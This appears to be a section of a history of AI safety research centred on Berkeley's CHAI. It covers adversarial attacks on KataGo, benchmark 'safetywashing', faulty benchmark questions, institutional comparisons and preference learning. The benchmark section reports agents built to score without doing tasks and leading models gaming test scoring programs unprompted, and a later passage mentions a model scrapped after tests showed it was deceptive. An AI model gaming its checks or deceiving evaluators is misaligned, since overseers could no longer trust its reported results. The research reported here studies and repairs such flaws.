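Robustness also includes withstanding opponents who deliberately look for weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, against such opponents. MIT, Berkeley and FAR AI, a research non-profit, ran the project jointly. Adam Gleave, who managed it, listed affiliations with both Berkeley and FAR AI, and Russell and Levine advised.

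Wang and colleagues looked for such weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. Weaknesses seemed unlikely because KataGo had learned by playing against copies of itself, which should have exposed its mistakes. They trained another program, the adversary, solely to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The adversary had to play legal moves, but it could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position. Their first adversary exploited a quirk of the scoring rules. They blocked that trick and trained a new adversary, using about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

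The new adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting well above the level of the best human players, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched enough to take over an hour per move. The adversary loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by steering it into a type of position that KataGo misjudges. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before its position collapses. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without a computer's help.

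Wang and colleagues concluded that high average performance does not guarantee good worst-case performance, and that robustness will require separate work. They acknowledged that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this type to its training. The original adversary then almost stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the improved version. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, a follow-up from FAR.AI, Mila and MIT, tested three defences more thoroughly:

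- Training on hand-made examples of the dangerous positions gave a version that never lost to the original adversary. Retraining the adversary brought its win rate back up to 92%, at 8% of the defence's computing cost.
- Nine rounds of training attacker and defender in turn gave a version that beat nearly every attack it had seen. A new adversary then won 81% of games, for less than 5% of the defender's computation.
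- Replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a different one did not remove the weakness.

The defences made attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched more deeply. At the highest search setting, the last attacker from the nine rounds won only 42% of games against the final defender. But most of the successful attacks were variations on the original attack, which people can easily teach a beginner to avoid. This is discouraging for reward learning, because a reward network also faces a system that benefits from its mistakes, and it is unlikely to evaluate what people want as well as KataGo evaluates Go positions.

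### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Hendrycks later moved to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, where he and others asked how much of this testing had measured safety at all. Ren and colleagues, most of them at the centre and two at Berkeley, checked whether more capable models also get better safety scores. If they do, a company can train a bigger model and present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

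They first collected the scores of dozens of language models on twelve tests of general ability, including MMLU and MATH. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of these scores along which the models differ most. This combination, which accounts for about 71% of the variation among chat models, served as each model's capability score. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. Identical rankings give 100%, unrelated ones 0% and opposite ones −100%. For image classifiers, they used ordinary ImageNet accuracy as the capability score.

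| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | The model recognises awkward photographs | 97.9% |
| ETHICS | It predicts common moral judgements | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Its answers are ones people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Calibration on MMLU | Its confidence matches its accuracy | 20.1% (with MMLU accuracy) |
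| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists tricks for getting harmful answers | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It does not just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks dangerous biological knowledge | −87.5% |

For comparison, the mathematics sections of the two main American college entrance tests correlate at 81.5%. Around half of the safety tests closely tracked capability. Hendrycks and Steven Basart had helped to build two of the tests with the worst results, ImageNet-A and ETHICS.

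A test that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. Ren and colleagues think that ImageNet-A may have measured something distinct from capability in earlier classifiers, and a model that understands morality better may well be safer. But they argue that safety researchers should work on problems that don't shrink as models grow. In the table, those are the problems with negative correlations, which get worse as capability increases.

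They also conclude that alignment theory is "a counterproductive paradigm" for choosing what to work on, but the evidence for this is weaker. They measure alignment with MT-Bench and a site where users vote for the answer they prefer, and neither has much to do with whether a machine would resist being switched off. Their results show that common alignment benchmarks don't measure what the theorists worry about, but they don't show that the worries are mistaken.

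This analysis classifies MMLU as a measure of capability, and Dan Hendrycks, who led MMLU's creation, helped to classify it that way. MMLU may still have helped safety indirectly, because people need to know what models can do before they can regulate them or prepare for them. But a popular test also gives companies something to compete on, and competing on MMLU meant building more capable models. The same questions can also be used to measure safety, through the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues reported this gap in 2020, and it is nearly independent of how much the model knows.

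The main defence of the Berkeley benchmarks is that they brought mainstream researchers to safety questions. Researchers have to accept an unfamiliar theory before they can contribute to work on assistance games, whereas with ImageNet-C they could run a network they already had on corrupted images and report a score, which anyone could then try to improve on. This defence is plausible, but it is easier to show that researchers used the tests than that the tests changed what they cared about. Ren and colleagues note that early work on corrupted images offered scores that controlled for general ability, as Hendrycks and Dietterich's second score did, and that later researchers drifted towards scores that did not. Many of these later researchers were probably more interested in better classifiers than in safety.

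### Errors in the tests

Some of MMLU's questions were also faulty. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), a study led from Edinburgh, Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts recheck 100 questions in each of the test's 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.49% of the test is faulty. In virology, the figure was 57% of the checked questions, often because the answer key was wrong. One formal logic question treats two equivalent formulas as different.

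These errors matter most when scores are high and close together. One version of Meta's Llama 3.1 ranked 16th on the original virology questions but tied for first when the faulty ones were removed. Gema and colleagues also found that in law and logic some models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones, possibly because they had memorised the answer key, including its mistakes.

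Since then, much of the testing has moved to agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps using software tools. A program usually checks whether the agent succeeded, and the program can be wrong. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) offers a checklist for such tests and applies it to ten. Seven had flaws in the tasks, seven had flaws in how they measured success, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. Daniel Kang of the University of Illinois, the checklist's senior author, described some consequences of such flaws in a talk, *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* (2025). On one customer-service test, an agent that did nothing beat OpenAI's o3-mini. Fixing errors in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, changed 24% of the rankings.

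At Berkeley, Song, the doctoral student Hao Wang and three colleagues built an agent to cheat on benchmarks. Buntz (2026) reported in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the agent solved no tasks but scored 100% or close to it on six of eight leading agent tests, about 98% on a seventh and 73% on the eighth.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Song, 2026) reports that leading models sometimes start gaming their tests without anyone prompting them to. They exploit the test's scoring program much as the vacuum robot in Russell and Norvig's textbook exploits its reward for dirt, which is why the work matters for alignment as well as for the accuracy of leaderboards. The paper introduces BenchJack, which directs coding agents to search a benchmark for ways to score without doing the work, and which found 219 flaws across ten benchmarks. BenchJack also helped repair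 four benchmarks whose basic design was sound, reducing the share of tasks open to cheating from nearly 100% to under 10%.

Some newer tests already take such precautions. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, follows the 2025 checklist. It keeps the agent away from the test data, has a separate agent calculate the scores, and uses a third agent to look for cheating.

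## Berkeley compared with MIT, Stanford and Oxford, 2016 to 2026

### Counting papers

Berkeley, MIT and Stanford are roughly level in AI safety by the usual academic measures. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) counts English-language articles with at least one author from a given institution. The table below shows its figures for 2019 to 2024, plus a last column calculated from them. It includes Carnegie Mellon, which is ahead of all three, for comparison.

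| University | Articles | Citations per article | Highly cited articles | Highly cited share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon | 646 | 90.3 | 126 | 19.5% |
| MIT | 452 | 73.5 | 86 | 19.0% |
| Stanford | 445 | 71.1 | 93 | 20.9% |
| Berkeley | 412 | 84.4 | 87 | 21.1% |

ETO's *Documentation* defines an article as highly cited if it is in the top 10% for its year, so all four universities have about twice the average share of highly cited articles. Oxford is outside the top ten on both counts, though ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which used data to the end of 2023, placed Oxford among the ten institutions with the largest number of highly cited articles.

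Berkeley's lead over MIT and Stanford in citations per article is less impressive than it looks, because about three-quarters of each university's citations go to its highly cited articles, so a few papers can change the average a lot. The gap between Berkeley and MIT is about 4,500 citations. A commenter on *What holds AI safety together*, a study of co-authorship among safety researchers, said that one early paper, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", had about 5,000.

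The larger difficulty is that ETO's definition of AI safety makes its counts a poor proxy for alignment research, probably most of all for Oxford. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* describes research on making AI systems do their intended job with few harmful side effects. This includes alignment and reward learning, but also explainability, biased training data and user education. ETO usually leaves out research agendas and is less likely to count a paper whose main contribution is to reframe a problem. A paper on explaining a medical program's diagnoses could therefore qualify, while much of what Oxford's philosophers wrote about AI would not.

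ETO also gives a university full credit for a paper even if only one of its many authors works there. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) instead divided the credit by authorship in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They counted 828 Stanford papers on generative AI between January 2020 and March 2025, 607 from MIT and 421 from Berkeley. Berkeley's papers averaged 23 citations each and Stanford's averaged 24. These figures cover all generative AI research, so they are a better measure of the size of each university's effort than of its interest in safety.

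Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six American universities they tracked. They probably understated the companies' lead, because their data seem to lack OpenAI's main paper on RLHF, which had 13,000 citations.

Safety research has also spread well beyond the groups that specialise in it. At ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conferences, safety papers rose from 9 of the 2,701 accepted in 2019 (0.3%) to 999 of 11,979 in 2026 (8.3%), not counting NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. The total over the whole period is 2,328. Even a group that publishes steadily therefore accounts for a smaller share of the field than it did. A language model classified the papers by title and abstract, counting fairness and explainability separately from safety. Five of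 the nine safety papers in 2019 had a known link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 (about 16%) of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with full text available.

### What each university worked on

The specialist groups are small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that 10 people worked full-time on technical safety at CHAI, 9 in Jacob Steinhardt's Berkeley group and 5 in Dawn Song's. Its estimates for MIT are 10 in Dylan Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group and 5 in Max Tegmark's group, and its estimate for the Stanford Center for AI Safety is 20. The numbers are guesses based on the groups' websites. One commenter, who works on technical safety in academia, objected that they leave out researchers who do similar work without calling it AI safety.

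**MIT.** Hadfield-Menell's group is the closest to CHAI in subject, since he was the first author of the assistance-game papers. Its best-known work is probably the 2023 survey of open problems in RLHF, which Stephen Casper of MIT led with Xander Davies of Harvard. The survey covers each stage of RLHF, from collecting people's judgements to training a reward model and then training the final system on it. For each stage, it separates problems that better RLHF might solve from those that need a different method.

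Some of the problems in the second group, such as goal misgeneralisation and disagreement between people, had already come up in the dispute over assistance games. Another problem is that people cannot reliably judge work that is too hard for them. Casper and his co-authors concluded that developers should not rely on RLHF alone, and proposed that companies disclose how they use it so that outsiders can check it.

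The survey has more than thirty authors, including Anca Dragan, several Berkeley doctoral students, and Dorsa Sadigh, a Berkeley graduate who teaches at Stanford. It is hard to credit the paper to MIT rather than Berkeley, and under ETO's rule, a paper like this counts in full for all three universities.

Researchers at Stanford have worked more directly on the language models that companies sell. In 2022 Percy Liang, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues released HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which tested 30 models under the same conditions. Before that, developers had chosen their own tests, and the average model had results on only 17.9% of HELM's 16 core tasks. Liang's team raised this to 96%. They measured accuracy and other properties, including whether a model's confidence was justified, whether small changes to a question made it less accurate, and how often it produced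 toxic text.

Stanford's HELM used Berkeley's MMLU as one of its core tasks. While MMLU was a new exam, HELM was a way to compare models fairly on mostly existing exams and to show the trade-offs between accuracy and other qualities.

Stanford's second major contribution changed how developers train models on human preferences. Ordinary RLHF trains a language model to score highly on the learned reward without straying too far from its starting point. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues showed in 2023 that developers can skip the separate reward function. They started from a known result about the best possible outcome of RLHF training, in which the probability of an answer y is

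π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gave the answer, r(y) is its reward, and β sets how strongly training discourages straying. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a given question, so it cancels out of any comparison between two answers. The model's own probabilities therefore imply a reward, and developers can adjust them until that reward predicts people's choices. If β is 1 and training has doubled the probability of one answer and halved that of another, the implied chance that a person prefers the first is 2/(2 + 0.5), or 80%. Rafailov and colleagues called the method direct preference optimisation. It is simpler and cheaper than ordinary RLHF, and it spread quickly among developers of open models.

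Direct preference optimisation was a success for learning from preferences, but it moved further from the assistance game. The 2017 RLHF system at least trained several reward predictors that could disagree. Standard direct preference optimisation keeps no separate estimate of what people want, so it cannot represent uncertainty about what they want.

**Oxford.** Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, eleven years before CHAI opened. Its work was mainly conceptual and helped define problems that Berkeley later formalised. For example, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) described the concern that the off-switch game later modelled mathematically. Oxford researchers then found faults in the formal versions. Stuart Armstrong was working at the institute when he and Sören Mindermann proved their result about irrational agents.

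Strauss and colleagues treat Russell and Bostrom as sources of the same outlook, and think it gives too much weight to unlikely catastrophes and too little to the harms of products already on sale. They say this outlook spread through company research and eventually reached universities through centres such as CHAI. That order looks wrong for Berkeley, because CHAI opened within a year of OpenAI and five years before Anthropic.

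The institute closed in April 2024. By its own account, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had stopped it from raising money or hiring since 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff contracts. CHAI also depends on donors, but it is part of a computer science laboratory and its director is a senior professor there. That has probably made it more secure, although one closure is weak evidence about what keeps such centres open.

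By the time the institute closed, its kind of research had also lost its central place in the field. *A genealogy of AI safety* lists 323 events in the field from 2005 to June 2026. Foundations and strategy account for 67% of the events up to 2013 but only 6% of those since 2024. The direction of the change is clear enough, but its size is uncertain because the list has much more detail for recent years.

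Alignment research continues elsewhere in Oxford. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, whose results on misspecification weakened the case for reward learning, worked in the computer science department. They wrote the 2022 paper on ambiguous rewards with Russell and Adam Gleave of Berkeley. Yarin Gal's machine-learning group studies uncertainty in neural networks. In 2024 Sebastian Farquhar, Gal and colleagues published a way to detect some of the false answers that language models invent. They ask a model the same question several times, group the answers by meaning and calculate their entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are. Ten answers that agree have an entropy of 0. An even split between two meanings has an entropy of 1 bit, a sign that the model is guessing. The method cannot detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

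### Where Berkeley's people went

CHAI's *Our People* lists fifteen former doctoral students among its alumni, with the posts they moved to:

| Kind of employer | Number | People |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 3 | Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Sadigh (Stanford), Jaime Fernández Fisac (Princeton) |
| AI developers | 5 | Rohin Shah and Michael Dennis (Google DeepMind), Sam Toyer and Olivia Watkins (OpenAI), Smitha Milli (Meta) |
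| Safety non-profits | 5 | Gleave and Vael Gates (FAR.AI), Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety), Lawrence Chan (METR), Daniel Filan (MATS) |
| Other companies | 2 | Thanard Kurutach (Cruise), Thomas Krendl Gilbert (Hortus AI) |

METR tests what AI models can do, and MATS trains new safety researchers. The list omits people such as Andrea Bajcsy, who according to Russell became a professor at Carnegie Mellon. It includes Hendrycks, who worked mostly outside CHAI.

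Faculty have also taken on outside work. Dragan joined Google DeepMind in 2024 to lead its safety and alignment work, though CHAI still lists her as a Berkeley professor. That year, Steinhardt co-founded Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for examining AI systems.

Ten of the fifteen alumni went to an AI developer or a safety non-profit, including Gleave and Hendrycks, who founded or run theirs. These careers are the strongest evidence of Berkeley's influence outside its own papers, though Berkeley may simply have admitted people who would have done this work anyway.

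The alumni's biographies offer some evidence on each side. Hadfield-Menell turned towards safety at Berkeley, after a master's degree in engineering at MIT. Dennis worked on theoretical computer science before he joined CHAI. Berkeley plausibly made a difference for these two. Filan had already worked with Marcus Hutter and others on whether an AI would rewrite its own goals. Shah began his doctorate on program synthesis, the automatic writing of software, and joined CHAI in his fourth year because he had become convinced that safety mattered. As far as his biography shows, Berkeley did not cause that conviction, but it gave him somewhere to act on it.

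Berkeley could help students even if it selected those who already wanted to work on alignment. They still needed a supervisor, money and colleagues, and few universities offered all three in 2016. Without CHAI, Shah might have finished a thesis on program synthesis and moved into safety later, or gone to a non-profit with less contact with mainstream research. A fair test of Berkeley's contribution would compare the students it admitted with similar applicants it narrowly rejected.

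People have had the same argument about papers. In a discussion of *TAI safety bibliographic database*, a catalogue of research on the safety of very powerful AI, one commenter suggested that some of the listed work would have appeared even if nobody had been worried about such AI. Another thought similar papers would probably have come out within three years, but called it unreasonable to require a longer lead than that, and added that most of the CHAI and DeepMind papers in the catalogue would also fail that stricter test. Three years is a substantial lead in machine learning, but much less than people usually credit to the founder of a subject.

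Tracing doctorates can also exaggerate a university's influence. Liang, who led HELM, has a Berkeley doctorate, but he finished it in 2011, when the university had little or no alignment research. The intellectual link is more plausible for Chelsea Finn, a senior author of direct preference optimisation, who took her doctorate at Berkeley under Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine and worked there on inverse reinforcement learning.

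*What holds AI safety together*, a study by doctoral students in social science, maps co-authorship among the 1,815 people who wrote 200 prominent safety papers between 2015 and 2025. It measures how often each person lies on the shortest chain of co-authors between two others. Fewer than 10% of these people had belonged to more than one institution, but they made up over 60% of the top quarter on this measure. Most of them had moved in mid-career, rather than as new graduates taking a first job in industry. Universities were central to the network, while the leading companies published many papers but mostly wrote them among themselves.

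The study is probably somewhat biased toward Berkeley, because its selection of papers was checked against four reading lists, one of which was CHAI's. Its finding about companies helps show what Berkeley lost when researchers left. When Hadfield-Menell went to MIT and Gleave to FAR.AI, they kept working with Berkeley, as they did on the KataGo attack. Researchers who join a company are less likely to keep writing with their old colleagues. They may also publish less, since Strauss and colleagues found that the number of public papers from Google DeepMind fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, possibly for competitive reasons.

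Berkeley is also no longer the obvious place to go for alignment research. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that FAR.AI and Transluce have 15 people each, more than CHAI, and that Hadfield-Menell's group is as large as CHAI, which he left. This may be good for the field as a whole, but it is awkward for CHAI, which has to compete with its own graduates for students and money.

Researchers have also moved to Berkeley. CHAI's research fellows include Michael Cohen, who took his doctorate at Oxford, and Ben Plaut, who took his at Stanford. Cohen studies the conditions under which a machine that plans far ahead would escape human control, and has worked on rules to prevent it. Plaut studies how models respond to unfamiliar inputs, and thinks many safety failures happen because models handle such inputs badly.

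### CHAI in 2026

CHAI's interests have widened, and Cohen and Plaut are typical of that change. Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at the centre, works on systems that recommend news, and Brian Judge studies the political economy of AI. Among the professors now affiliated with CHAI, Emma Pierson works on inequality and health care, and Serina Chang works on public health. Work on assistance games continues, most visibly in the 2025 Minecraft experiments, as one of many lines of research.

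CHAI held its tenth annual workshop from 4 to 7 June 2026 at Asilomar, California, and planned to invite about 250 researchers, practitioners and policymakers. Its government-funded workshop in 2022 had 51 participants. The call for posters in CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) lists fifteen subjects, including interpretability, guardrails for language models, AI governance and the formal verification of AI systems. Assistance games share one entry with human-AI collaboration. The list shows what the organisers hoped to attract, not necessarily what was presented, but it is much broader than CHAI's programme in 2016.

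The field has changed in the same direction. *A genealogy of AI safety* records no events after 2021 for value learning, the subject CHAI began with, although papers on it still appear. The number of papers on RLHF rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Learning from human preferences became ordinary engineering, and most people who do it have no reason to think about Berkeley.

Russell has become wary of the word "alignment". In The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, he responded to OpenAI's decision to scrap a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed it was deceptive, by saying "I think it's about time." A fuller account of the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), reports that he first used the term in 2014 and now regrets it because it leads people to think the only solution is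 a machine that knows exactly what they want, which he considers unattainable. He also rejects the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run. Both points follow from the assistance game.
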